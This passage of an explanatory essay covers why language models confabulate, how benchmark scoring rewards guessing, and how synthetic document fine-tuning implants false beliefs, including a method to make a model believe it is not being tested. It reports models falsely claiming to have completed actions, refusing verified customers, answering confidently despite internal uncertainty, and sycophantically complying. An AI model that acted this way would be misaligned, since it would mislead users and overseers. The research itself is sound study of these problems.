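| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, every number in the column is positive, so even guessing a birthday at random raises the expected score. A model that guessed 365 strangers' birthdays would on average score one point and give 364 people false information, while an honest model that said it didn't know would score zero.

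Some human exams work this way too, and students bluff on them. Others, including older versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its confidence threshold, because the best policy is then to answer only when confidence exceeds that threshold, whatever it is. If the threshold isn't stated, a cautious model is best for some users and a bold one for others, so no single score can rank them.

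The arithmetic behind the scoring argument is plainly right. The paper also claims that test scores are the main reason models still confabulate, but its evidence is a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment in which developers trained similar models under different scoring rules. Customers may also influence developers, since they may complain about invented answers or about a chatbot that keeps declining to answer.

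Grading has begun to change, at least in part. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into a widely followed index. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 10% of the index now depends on how many factual questions a model gets right and another 5% on how rarely it gives a wrong answer when it can't give a right one. With those weights, if a model gets half the questions right, answers a quarter wrongly and declines the rest, another guess should raise its score only if it is more than two-thirds sure of the answer. Another 10% comes from a hard general exam that still marks answers only right or wrong.

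### Signals of familiarity inside a model

A model can sensibly decline to answer only if something in it tracks whether it has the fact. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate their chance of getting a question right before answering it. The estimates were fairly good on the kinds of questions used in training, but less well calibrated on new kinds.

In 2024 Javier Ferrando and colleagues found patterns of activity inside Google's Gemma 2 models that appeared for familiar films, songs, cities and athletes, and others that appeared for unfamiliar ones. When they strengthened the "unfamiliar" pattern, the chat model refused to answer questions about famous people. When they strengthened the "familiar" one, it made up facts about people who didn't exist. They had found the patterns using the base model, before post-training, so post-training had probably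 connected refusal to a signal that was already there.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Activity that leads the model to decline a question is on by default, and a familiar name suppresses it. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan, but says it has no record of Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers switched on the activity that marks a name as familiar, the model said that Batkin played chess.

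The signal can also misfire on its own. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write (Hinton was a co-author). Karpathy's name was evidently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model couldn't recall any of his papers. Familiarity with a name is only a rough proxy for having the answer, and it is least reliable for people who are fairly well known. Lindsey's team cautioned that their tracing method worked satisfactorily on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

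An older experiment shows how a model can have information about a question and still answer as if it didn't. In *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), 13 models wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts they had just made up, in 17 subjects from physics to religion. Each question had four options, and the model that wrote it marked one as correct. Other models picked the marked option 54% of the time on questions written from scratch, against 25% by chance. Agreement rose to 86% on questions where the first model had initially written a textbook-style paragraph about its invented concept, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph.

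The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did far worse than the models. In questions based on a paragraph, the marked option was often the longest, but picking the longest option didn't fully explain the models' scores. The models were trained on similar text in similar ways, so they presumably assigned high probability to the same inventions.

When Zhou and colleagues showed the models a paragraph and asked whether it described a real concept, the models often identified it as invented. In the main quiz, they were much less likely to choose the fifth option, "this question cannot be answered since the concept does not exist". The two tests aren't quite equivalent, because a paragraph offers more to judge by than a single question, and asking whether something is real suggests that it might not be. The quiz also told the models to reply only with a letter, but that instruction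 alone didn't determine the result, since Claude 3 Opus still declined more than half of the questions written from scratch. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results can't be applied to current ones.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and counts abstentions separately from errors. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero in November 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on the current version, from which the company has removed questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience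 v1.1*).

The test also yields a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. A model that gets 90% of questions right and 6% wrong has a rate of 60%, while one that gets 10% right and 27% wrong has a rate of only 30%, even though it gives wrong answers far more often. The table therefore also shows wrong answers as a share of all questions, calculated from the published figures.

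| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium setting) | 1.1 | at most 66% | under 5% | 4% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 tried to answer 93.4% of the questions. Its shares of right and wrong answers were both 1.8 percentage points higher than Fable 5's, so the two models' net scores were level. If each wrong answer had subtracted 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5 would have scored about 4 points higher.

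Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon differ much more. Fable 5.2 gets more questions right than any other model, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon almost always declines or gives a partial answer instead. Fable wins under the test's penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would give Fable a score of −29, and Gemini would beat it even with only 6% of its answers right. Either model might answer more cautiously, though, if the instructions stated the penalty. A model can evidently be cautious without knowing much, since the tiny LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%.

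Developers can change a model's caution without changing its knowledge. Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 56% of the questions right in the original test and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55%. The successor's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. That means that on about one question in six, the older model gave a wrong answer and the newer one didn't.

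Newer models aren't always more cautious. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5's accuracy was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate was also 14 points higher, at 50%. Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 answered confidently while it was unsure. In those cases the model apparently had a signal of its uncertainty that its answer didn't reflect. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

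What a model does when it lacks a fact also depends on the kind of question. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 12 languages on facts from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. The model was wrong 12.1% of the time and answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report.

### How people fill gaps

Some people with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking, will describe in detail a trip they say they took yesterday, when they actually spent the day in hospital. They believe what they say, so they aren't lying, and this is what "confabulation" originally meant.

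Healthy people also remember things that didn't happen. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words. One list included "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", but not "sleep". In one experiment people recalled such missing words 55% of the time, and many were sure they had heard them.

Hinton thinks that models do much the same. "Confabulation is a signature of human memory," he told MIT Technology Review in 2023. He argues that brains and neural networks both rebuild what they recall from the strengths of connections, rather than retrieving stored sentences, so the same process produces true and false memories. He has often given the example of John Dean, Richard Nixon's lawyer, who testified about White House meetings without knowing they had been recorded. In 1981 the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with the transcripts. Dean's account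 of one important meeting was wrong in almost every detail, but he was right that Nixon had been part of a cover-up.

Hinton's comparison works well for how an invented detail arises. In both people and models, the process that produces true details also produces invented ones that are typical of their kind. But Dean had been in the room, and Roediger and McDermott's volunteers had just heard a dozen words about sleep, whereas DeepSeek-V3 apparently had nothing similar to go on when it gave Kalai three birthdays. People usually notice quickly when they know nothing about a question. Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey found in 1981 that people say "I don't know" fastest when they have no relevant information at all, which suggests that they don't need to search their memory for long.

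People do bluff when the wording of a question encourages it. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues reported on a survey that asked about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which didn't exist. About a third of respondents offered an opinion on it, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. The form of the question similarly changed how willing the models in Zhou's quiz were to answer.

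The feeling of knowing is psychologists' term for the sense that you know an answer you can't yet produce. Joseph Hart tested it in 1965 by asking people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't recall an answer, he asked whether they would recognise it. They later recognised more of the answers they had felt they knew than of the others, so the feeling helped predict what they knew, as did the estimates of Kadavath's models.

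The feeling can be wrong for the same reason as the signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems until they remembered some of the answers. When a familiar pair of numbers came up with a different operation, people often judged in a split second that they knew the answer, although they had never seen that problem. The familiar numbers triggered the feeling, as Karpathy's name triggered the signal in the model.

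Patients who confabulate show that, in people, checking a memory can fail separately from storing one. Those who persistently act on invented memories usually have damage to the underside of the frontal lobes or to connected regions. People with damage confined to the hippocampus may forget just as much, but they mostly say they can't remember. If Hinton is right that everyone invents some of what they remember, then healthy people seem more reliable largely because they catch more of the inventions before speaking. By that comparison, a model that guesses most of the time when it lacks a fact has a weak check on its answers. The two Gemini 3 models suggest that developers can strengthen this check while the store of facts stays about the same.

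## How false claims are learned in training

A model can also give a wrong answer without guessing, when it has learned a false claim from its training text. Pretraining stores true and false statements in the same way, so the question is whether anything about a false claim makes a model learn it less readily. A careful reader gives less weight to a claim from a dubious source, and hardly any to one that comes with a warning that it is false.

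Researchers study this with synthetic document fine-tuning, in which they train a finished model further on thousands of machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. Safety researchers developed the method. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) mentions one of their purposes, which is to make a model believe nobody is testing it, so that it can't behave well just for the test.

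*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measured how deeply models absorb such claims. It mostly used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square) |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
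| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 (they voted to keep them) |
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | An uprising against Syria's President Assad failed in December 2024 (it succeeded) |

Events dated after the training data ends are the least informative, because the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. One event on the published list, an attack on two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, really happened.

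One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers use frozen butter and heat the oven to 450°F (232°C) for a cake. The usual temperature is about 350°F (177°C).

For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. Another model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote the documents and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost roughly $80 per claim. The researchers then trained Llama to predict this text, as in pretraining. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because models trained only on the generated documents tended to bring up the subject where it wasn't relevant. For example, a model trained on false claims about a drug for motor neurone disease could mention the drug when giving careers advice.

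For comparison, they also tried putting the claim in the model's instructions, and editing selected weights directly.

### The cake claim in three tests

Slocum and colleagues count a claim as a deep belief if the model treats it like something it learned in pretraining. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. A model that had only memorised the false baking temperature of 450°F would repeat it when asked about cakes and ignore it elsewhere. So the researchers asked the model for code for a smart oven, advice on safety in a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on baking temperature only through how long the ovens last. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous answers.

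The fine-tuned model used 450°F even in the budget estimate. Across the 24 claims, fine-tuning and plain instructions both carried over to distant questions like this one, while editing the weights mostly failed. The fine-tuned models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the forgeries were in English. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, rather than on varied documents, did as well on direct questions but used the claim much less in distant reasoning. Similarly, in the experiments with invented events, varied accounts taught models more than lists did.

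The researchers then challenged the models in three ways. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a passage containing the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Models that had only received the claim in their instructions often gave it up, but most of the fine-tuned models kept it. The model taught the false Kansas result defended it throughout a debate, citing a detail from the forged story about high turnout in conservative rural counties.

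Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before it answers, learned the cake claim from the same kind of documents. In one transcript it reasoned for nearly 1,000 tokens, noted that 350°F is common advice, and settled on 450°F. Across six claims, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suspect that reasoning training gives models little practice in criticising what they already believe.

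Behaviour can't show whether a model that acts on a false claim still registers it as false, so the researchers also used probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, in this case to separate true statements from false ones. In the fine-tuned models, the probes mostly classed the false claim as true and the correct fact as false, except for the most egregious claims.

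Unlike *Believe It or Not*, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives separate probe results for the cake claim, in two smaller Llama models. On a scale where 0 is false and 1 is true, the claim's score rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in a model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 0.09 to 0.47 in one with 8 billion. Scores for related claims rose from 0.48 to 0.75 in the smaller model and barely moved in the larger one.

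The same post reports that ordinary true and false statements became harder to tell apart after training on false facts. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to 0.78 after training on the cake documents. But training on mathematics problems instead lowered it to 0.75, so the false content may not be the cause. Sutradhar and Roger found that ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning also weakened a model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones.

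Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single model and searched for any direction in its internal activity that would separate the false from the true. They found one that worked for most of the false facts, but it missed all the events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it. This difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved the false facts. The forged documents used words of surprise far more often than normal web pages do, and the probe seems to have detected that.

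Sutradhar and Roger used another method on a smaller Qwen model. They measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" surfaced in its middle layers while it answered. Those words surfaced when a fine-tuned model dealt with false claims it hadn't been trained on, but much less when it stated the claim it had learned.

Llama partly resisted false claims that contradict basic knowledge. Its belief in them stayed brittle, and it could act on a claim in one setting and reject it in another. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. When the researchers put the true and false accounts side by side and asked which was likelier, the fine-tuned models did not reliably choose the egregiously false ones. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well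 how firmly the fine-tuned model would believe it (an $r^2$ of about 0.6 on most measures).

### What the training depended on

The researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Repeated training on a smaller set worked nearly as well for plausible claims, but not for implausible ones. Belief in a made-up programming convention was 80% when the model was trained once on 40,000 documents and 50% when it was trained repeatedly on 2,000.

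In these experiments, the forgeries made up half of the text, they came after all the model's other training, and hardly anything in the other half contradicted them. The results therefore don't show that anybody could change what a model believes by slipping 10,000 pages into its pretraining, where those five million tokens would be about one three-millionth of a 15-trillion-token corpus. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also used false cake documents, and found that such concentrated training leaves easily readable marks in a model's activity, which reveal the implanted subject even while the model processes unrelated web pages. Ordinary pretraining spreads its facts much more thinly.

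The findings on sources are the most relevant to credulity. Slocum and colleagues had Claude rewrite the finished documents in several ways. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to nobody in particular. All three produced about the same level of belief in the model. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some measures, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

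Realism also mattered little. An early batch of documents contained obvious signs of forgery, such as an unfilled "[Name Here]". Removing these signs helped much less than making the documents agree with one another and state the claim plainly.

Before training, the original Llama rated the forged documents on most of the subjects as highly machine-generated. Training on them still changed its answers, so the learning did not depend on the model mistaking the forgeries for real text. After training, the fine-tuned models rated the documents on their own subject as more realistic than the original had, and they rated those about the Kansas vote as more realistic than genuine web text.

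Slocum and colleagues then put a warning at the top of every document. The short version stated that the document was synthetic and had been added to the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts, and another called the text a fake from "Makebelievistan". The warnings reduced the model's belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in other claims. Yet the model easily spotted the warning when the researchers showed it such a document and asked whether the document was trustworthy. Training the model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the method made no difference.

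The way models learn suggests why a warning might do so little. Let $w$ be the warning and $r$ the text of a recipe up to the temperature. Training on the document reduces the penalty

$$-\log p(450 \mid w, r)$$

An ideal learner would make 450 more likely after the warning without changing its answers to ordinary questions. But the penalty involves only text that follows the warning, and the same weights also produce the answers to ordinary questions. Making 450 more likely after the warning therefore tends to make it more likely in those answers too. To counteract this, the training text would need many pages giving the right temperature, but a random sample of the web has very little about baking cakes.

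The researchers did stop the model from learning the claims as true when they trained it on conversations that opened with an instruction. The instruction contained the false story, stated that it was false and told the model to pretend it was true. When later questioned without the instruction, the model gave the true answers. Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its normal answers. The model may also have had little to learn from the conversations, because the instruction already contained the whole story. That can't be the full explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the false story and the model still learned plausible claims as true. A similar instruction at the top of a document instead of a conversation was only partly effective.

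Among open models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in the false claims stayed level or rose with size. GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study, learned the claims especially well, though it was trained on conversations because OpenAI didn't offer training on plain documents. Developers have since released several generations of models, and a newer one might react differently.

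### How a model can learn to trust a source

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave random aliases to famous people and trained a small open model, Pythia 2.8B, on definitions like "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. The training text also contained questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, which would describe xyz as a queen, for example, while definitions with the other tag never did.

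The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but this time without questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. Both tags were random strings, so only how reliable each had been in the earlier training could account for the difference. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs, and it was larger when the question asked only for the name behind an alias.

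The effect grew as the tag better predicted which definitions agreed with the answers, and it vanished when the tag predicted nothing. When the tag was right for 95% of the people, the model relied more on the tag than on whether the definition matched the answers. The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

When the question asked for the name, the model did even better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This doesn't fit a simple account based on trust, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain it. When they ran both stages of training together, the model did better with the reliable tag.

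Both studies could be right if a sign of reliability affects learning only after other training text has shown how well it predicts what is true. In the alias experiment, other training text repeatedly confirmed the definitions with one tag and contradicted those with the other. Llama could work out what the warnings on the forged documents meant when asked, but nothing in its fine-tuning had shown that text below a warning is a bad guide to other text. The names of famous institutions such as Harvard may be weak signals for a similar reason, since many unreliable web pages mention them.

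A side experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage of training. The model learned more from "is" than from "is not" when the question asked for the person's name, but not when it asked about their life, such as which country they had lived in. On those questions, words whose meaning the model presumably knew had less effect than meaningless tags with a track record from the first stage.

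The studies also differ in what they could have detected. Slocum and colleagues changed the sources of a whole corpus at once, and all the documents still agreed with one another. On direct questions, belief in the plausible claims was already close to its maximum, so a better source could hardly raise it. The alias experiment, by contrast, was designed to detect small differences. A direct test would give the model documents from good sources that put the temperature at 350°F and documents from bad ones that put it at 450°F, and vary the number of each.

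Pretraining might teach some of this without anybody planning it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a Wikipedia article is more useful for predicting other text than a post on 4chan, an anonymous message board. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, a marker on useful passages helped a model remember them, which suggests that networks can learn such differences. But all these studies used artificial data, and nobody knows how strong the effect is in a commercial model.

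*The SMeL Test* (2025) suggests that models may be weak at judging sources because they often see one document at a time in training, and so get little practice at comparing what several sources claim about the same subject. It proposes labelling training documents with details such as the website they came from. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models tend to favour the more credible source when documents in their context conflict. They therefore have some ability to rank sources, but training on single documents may not use it.

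### False claims in human memory

People also come to believe things through repetition, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues found that students rated statements as more likely to be true if they had heard them in earlier sessions. Experimenters typically choose statements that are not obviously true or false, such as the claim that orchids grew wild on every continent. The average effect is about half a standard deviation, according to *CogBias* (2026). The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

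Repetition can make a statement seem truer even when people know better or have been told that the speaker is lying. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed that repetition raised the truth ratings of statements that contradicted what the participants knew. In 1992 Ian Begg and colleagues played people statements in voices that the researchers described as honest or lying. The participants later rated the liars' statements as less true than the honest speakers', but still as truer than statements they had never heard.

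*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the illusory truth effect largely disappears if people have to judge whether a statement is true when they first see it. There may be a parallel with Llama, which recognised a warning when asked about it but learned the claim anyway, since text prediction doesn't require a model to judge whether a document is true. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested repetition within a model's context rather than in training, and found the human pattern in only one of four models.

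Fiction is closer to a forged document, because the reader knows from the start that somebody made it up. In 2003 Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had students read short stories that contained claims about the world, some of them false. The students later gave some of the false claims as answers on a general-knowledge test, and tended to think they had known them before the experiment. In 2006 Marsh and Fazio warned readers that the stories might contain errors, but the warning didn't help. Asking readers to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

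In a further study in 2013, Fazio, Marsh and colleagues gave people the general-knowledge questions two weeks before the stories. Some correctly named Edison as the inventor of the light bulb, read a story that credited Franklin, and then answered "Franklin" when asked again. The stories misled people just as much about facts they had known as about facts they hadn't.

A correction doesn't always stop people from relying on a false claim. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire, including one about paint and gas cylinders in a closet. They later read that the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas for the fire. Giving readers evidence of another cause, such as arson, helped more than only telling them the closet had been empty.

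Slocum and colleagues saw something similar in models. Pointing out contradictions did little to weaken the false belief, but it weakened a lot when a simulated web search returned a full account of the true facts. This may not show good judgement, because the original model was also strongly swayed when the search returned the false account. The correction doesn't change the weights, so the false belief should return in the next conversation.

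Some of the differences between people and models have been measured. People's judgements shift after they meet a claim once or twice, while Llama needed thousands of documents, although a slightly higher rating for a statement about orchids is a much smaller change than a belief that survives a debate. A speaker's reputation affected people after a single hearing, but the credibility of the people named in the documents made no clear difference to Llama. Prior knowledge protected Llama from the worst falsehoods but didn't protect the readers of the stories. That comparison is also rough, because crediting Franklin with the light bulb is less absurd than one of the egregious claims in Llama's documents, that Western intelligence agencies had invented the Berlin Wall.

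Other differences are only assumed. Nobody has given a person thousands of consistent forgeries, each with a warning at the top, and measured what they believed afterwards. At 240 words a minute, it would take about 50 hours to read 2,000 of the documents and about 250 hours to read 10,000. If the false claim were about baking cakes, the reader would probably become suspicious long before the end, or bake a cake to test it. It's less certain that they would become suspicious of a claim they had no way to test.

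The nearest evidence comes from societies that controlled what people read. In 2015 Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic half a century later than those born before or after. But prejudice is different from a factual belief, such as one about ovens, and those children also grew up with rewards for agreeing and punishments for dissent. Llama's training on documents has no counterpart to those rewards and punishments.

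## How models judge what people and documents tell them

After training, a model receives new claims through its context and can examine them before it answers. The context often shows who is speaking and what other sources say. Avoiding gullibility should therefore be easier here than in training, where Llama absorbed forged pages almost regardless of who had supposedly written them.

### How people decide what to accept

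In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues called the ability to judge what other people tell us *epistemic vigilance*. We judge the source by whether the speaker is competent and means well, and the content by whether it fits what we already know. Vigilance differs from distrust because a vigilant listener also has to accept good claims. Sperber and colleagues argue that people must have this ability, since listeners who were regularly misled would do better to stop listening, and speakers would then have no reason to talk.

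Hugo Mercier, who worked on that paper, argues in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than most of us think, and that they reject good information more often than they accept bad. In experiments on advice, people typically move only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, though going halfway would usually make them more accurate. Mercier also thinks many false beliefs are shallow. In 2016 many Americans told pollsters they believed a rumour about children held captive at a Washington pizzeria, but only one man went there with a gun to free them.

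According to the truth-default theory of Timothy Levine, who studies deception, people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about 200 studies and found that people believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, which is hardly better than guessing. But assuming honesty is sensible if lies are rare. If nine statements in ten are honest, somebody who believes everything is right 90% of the time, while somebody who tries to spot lies as well as the people in those studies did is right only 60% of the time. Those people mostly had only the speaker's words and manner to judge by. When Pete Blair and colleagues also gave participants some background facts in a 2010 paper, accuracy rose to about 75%.

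Children start early to track how accurate a speaker has been. Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris had preschoolers listen to one adult who named familiar objects correctly and another who got them wrong. Four-year-olds mostly turned to the accurate adult to learn a new word. Three-year-olds are easier to fool. In 2010 Vikram Jaswal and colleagues had an adult repeatedly tell three-year-olds that a sticker was somewhere it wasn't, and many kept looking where the adult said.

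### Yielding is not the same as being gullible

A listener who gives in to every challenge accepts valid corrections as well as lies. Tests that only try to talk a model out of right answers measure how readily it gives in, so a model that ignored every challenge would get a perfect score.

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) challenged seven models' answers to exam questions, using only questions that a model answered the same way every time. A simulated user pushed for a wrong answer if the model's was correct and for the correct answer if it was wrong, using the same words in both cases. Some users simply disagreed, while others claimed expertise, cited a textbook or kept repeating themselves. For comparison, a neutral user only asked the model to double-check.

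The analysis uses signal detection theory, which separates how well somebody tells two situations apart from how readily they say yes. Let $H$ be the share of challenges a model yields to when the user is right, and $F$ the share when the user is wrong. The function $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. Then

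$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is zero for a model that yields to users equally often whether they are right or wrong. Bias, $c$, is negative for a model that yields readily and positive for one that rarely yields.

Take Ministral 3 8B, a small open model from the French company Mistral. When the user only asked it to double-check, it changed 33.3% of its wrong answers and 4.0% of its right ones. That gives

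$$d' = -0.43 - (-1.75) = 1.32, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.43 - 1.75) = 1.09$$

When the user cited a textbook, it gave up 90.5% of its wrong answers but also 80.7% of its right ones:

$$d' = 1.31 - 0.87 = 0.44, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.31 + 0.87) = -1.09$$

(The published values differ slightly because they include a correction for extreme rates.) The citation made the model much more likely to give in to challenges and much worse at telling good ones from bad. Since it did better without a citation, it evidently had some information about which of its answers were unreliable, but the citation outweighed that information.

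Four of the seven models were worse at telling whether the user was right when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. The citations should have helped any model that recognised the famous titles, because the textbooks were real when the user was right, such as *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen and colleagues, and invented when the user was wrong.

| Model | Disagreement: yields to wrong user | Yields to right user | $d'$ | Citation: yields to wrong user | Yields to right user | $d'$ |
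|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% | 40% | 1.63 | 14% | 70% | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 46% | 1.64 | 14% | 67% | 1.50 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% | 83% | 0.89 | 78% | 86% | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% | 84% | 0.85 | 81% | 91% | 0.44 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% | 90% | 0.62 | 74% | 86% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 79% | 0.68 | 97% | 93% | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 99% | too close to 100% to estimate | 96% | 98% | too close to 100% to estimate |

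Only OpenAI's two GPT-6 models distinguished well between right and wrong corrections, but even they rejected right ones more than half the time when the user merely disagreed.

Which bias is better depends on how often users are right. Suppose every user cites a textbook, 80% of challenges are right, and a model that doesn't yield keeps its first answer. Ministral 8B would then be correct about 76% of the time and GPT-6 Luna only 71%, because Luna rejects a third of valid corrections. If only 20% of challenges are right, Ministral would be correct 34% of the time and Luna 82%. Levine's argument about people works the same way, since believing nearly everything is a good policy only among honest speakers.

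Stronger wording had little effect. "I'm one of the recognised authorities on this subject" generally swayed models no more than "I work in this field", and the GPT-6 models tended to give in less to the more forceful statements. Models that gave in usually did so at the first challenge.

Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only if the system confirmed the customer's identity. Five models never made the change without confirmation in 960 conversations each. One of them was Llama, even though it had given up nearly every right answer under pressure. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, mostly after the customer claimed some kind of authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke it, but it refused half of the verified customers, and in a fifth of the conversations with verified customers it said it had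 changed the address when it hadn't.

So yielding on answers didn't predict yielding on actions. The support task was easier in one respect, because the instructions stated the rule and a system message settled whether it applied, so the models didn't have to judge whether anybody was telling the truth. All the conversations also came from one template.

The researchers told three of the models to change an answer only if it failed a re-check. When users claimed expertise, Llama gave in to those who were wrong 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also gave in less often to those who were right, 38% of the time, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna gave in less often but got no better at telling right users from wrong ones, and Ministral 3B hardly changed.

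Questions that a model gets wrong are probably harder for it, so it may yield more on them because it is less sure of its answer, regardless of how it judges the user. Basta and colleagues also did not test people. Bond and DePaulo's averages give people a $d'$ of about 0.2 on the same scale, well below the GPT-6 models, but spotting a stranger's lie is a different task from reworking an exam question.

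### Why models tend to agree

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can look like credulity even when a model has not been persuaded of anything. People also go along with claims they don't believe. In the 1950s Solomon Asch put volunteers in groups of actors who all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and the volunteers went along about a third of the time. They went along much less often when they could write their answers privately, so evidently many of them had seen the right answer.

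In 2025 Shan Chen and colleagues asked five models to write warnings telling people to avoid a brand-name drug and take the generic version instead, although the two were the same medicine. The models could match brand names to generic names well, so they had the knowledge to see that the request made no sense. Three OpenAI models complied every time.

Training on human approval encourages this. Developers usually turn people's comparisons of answers into a training signal with a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$ that predicts the comparisons:

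$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

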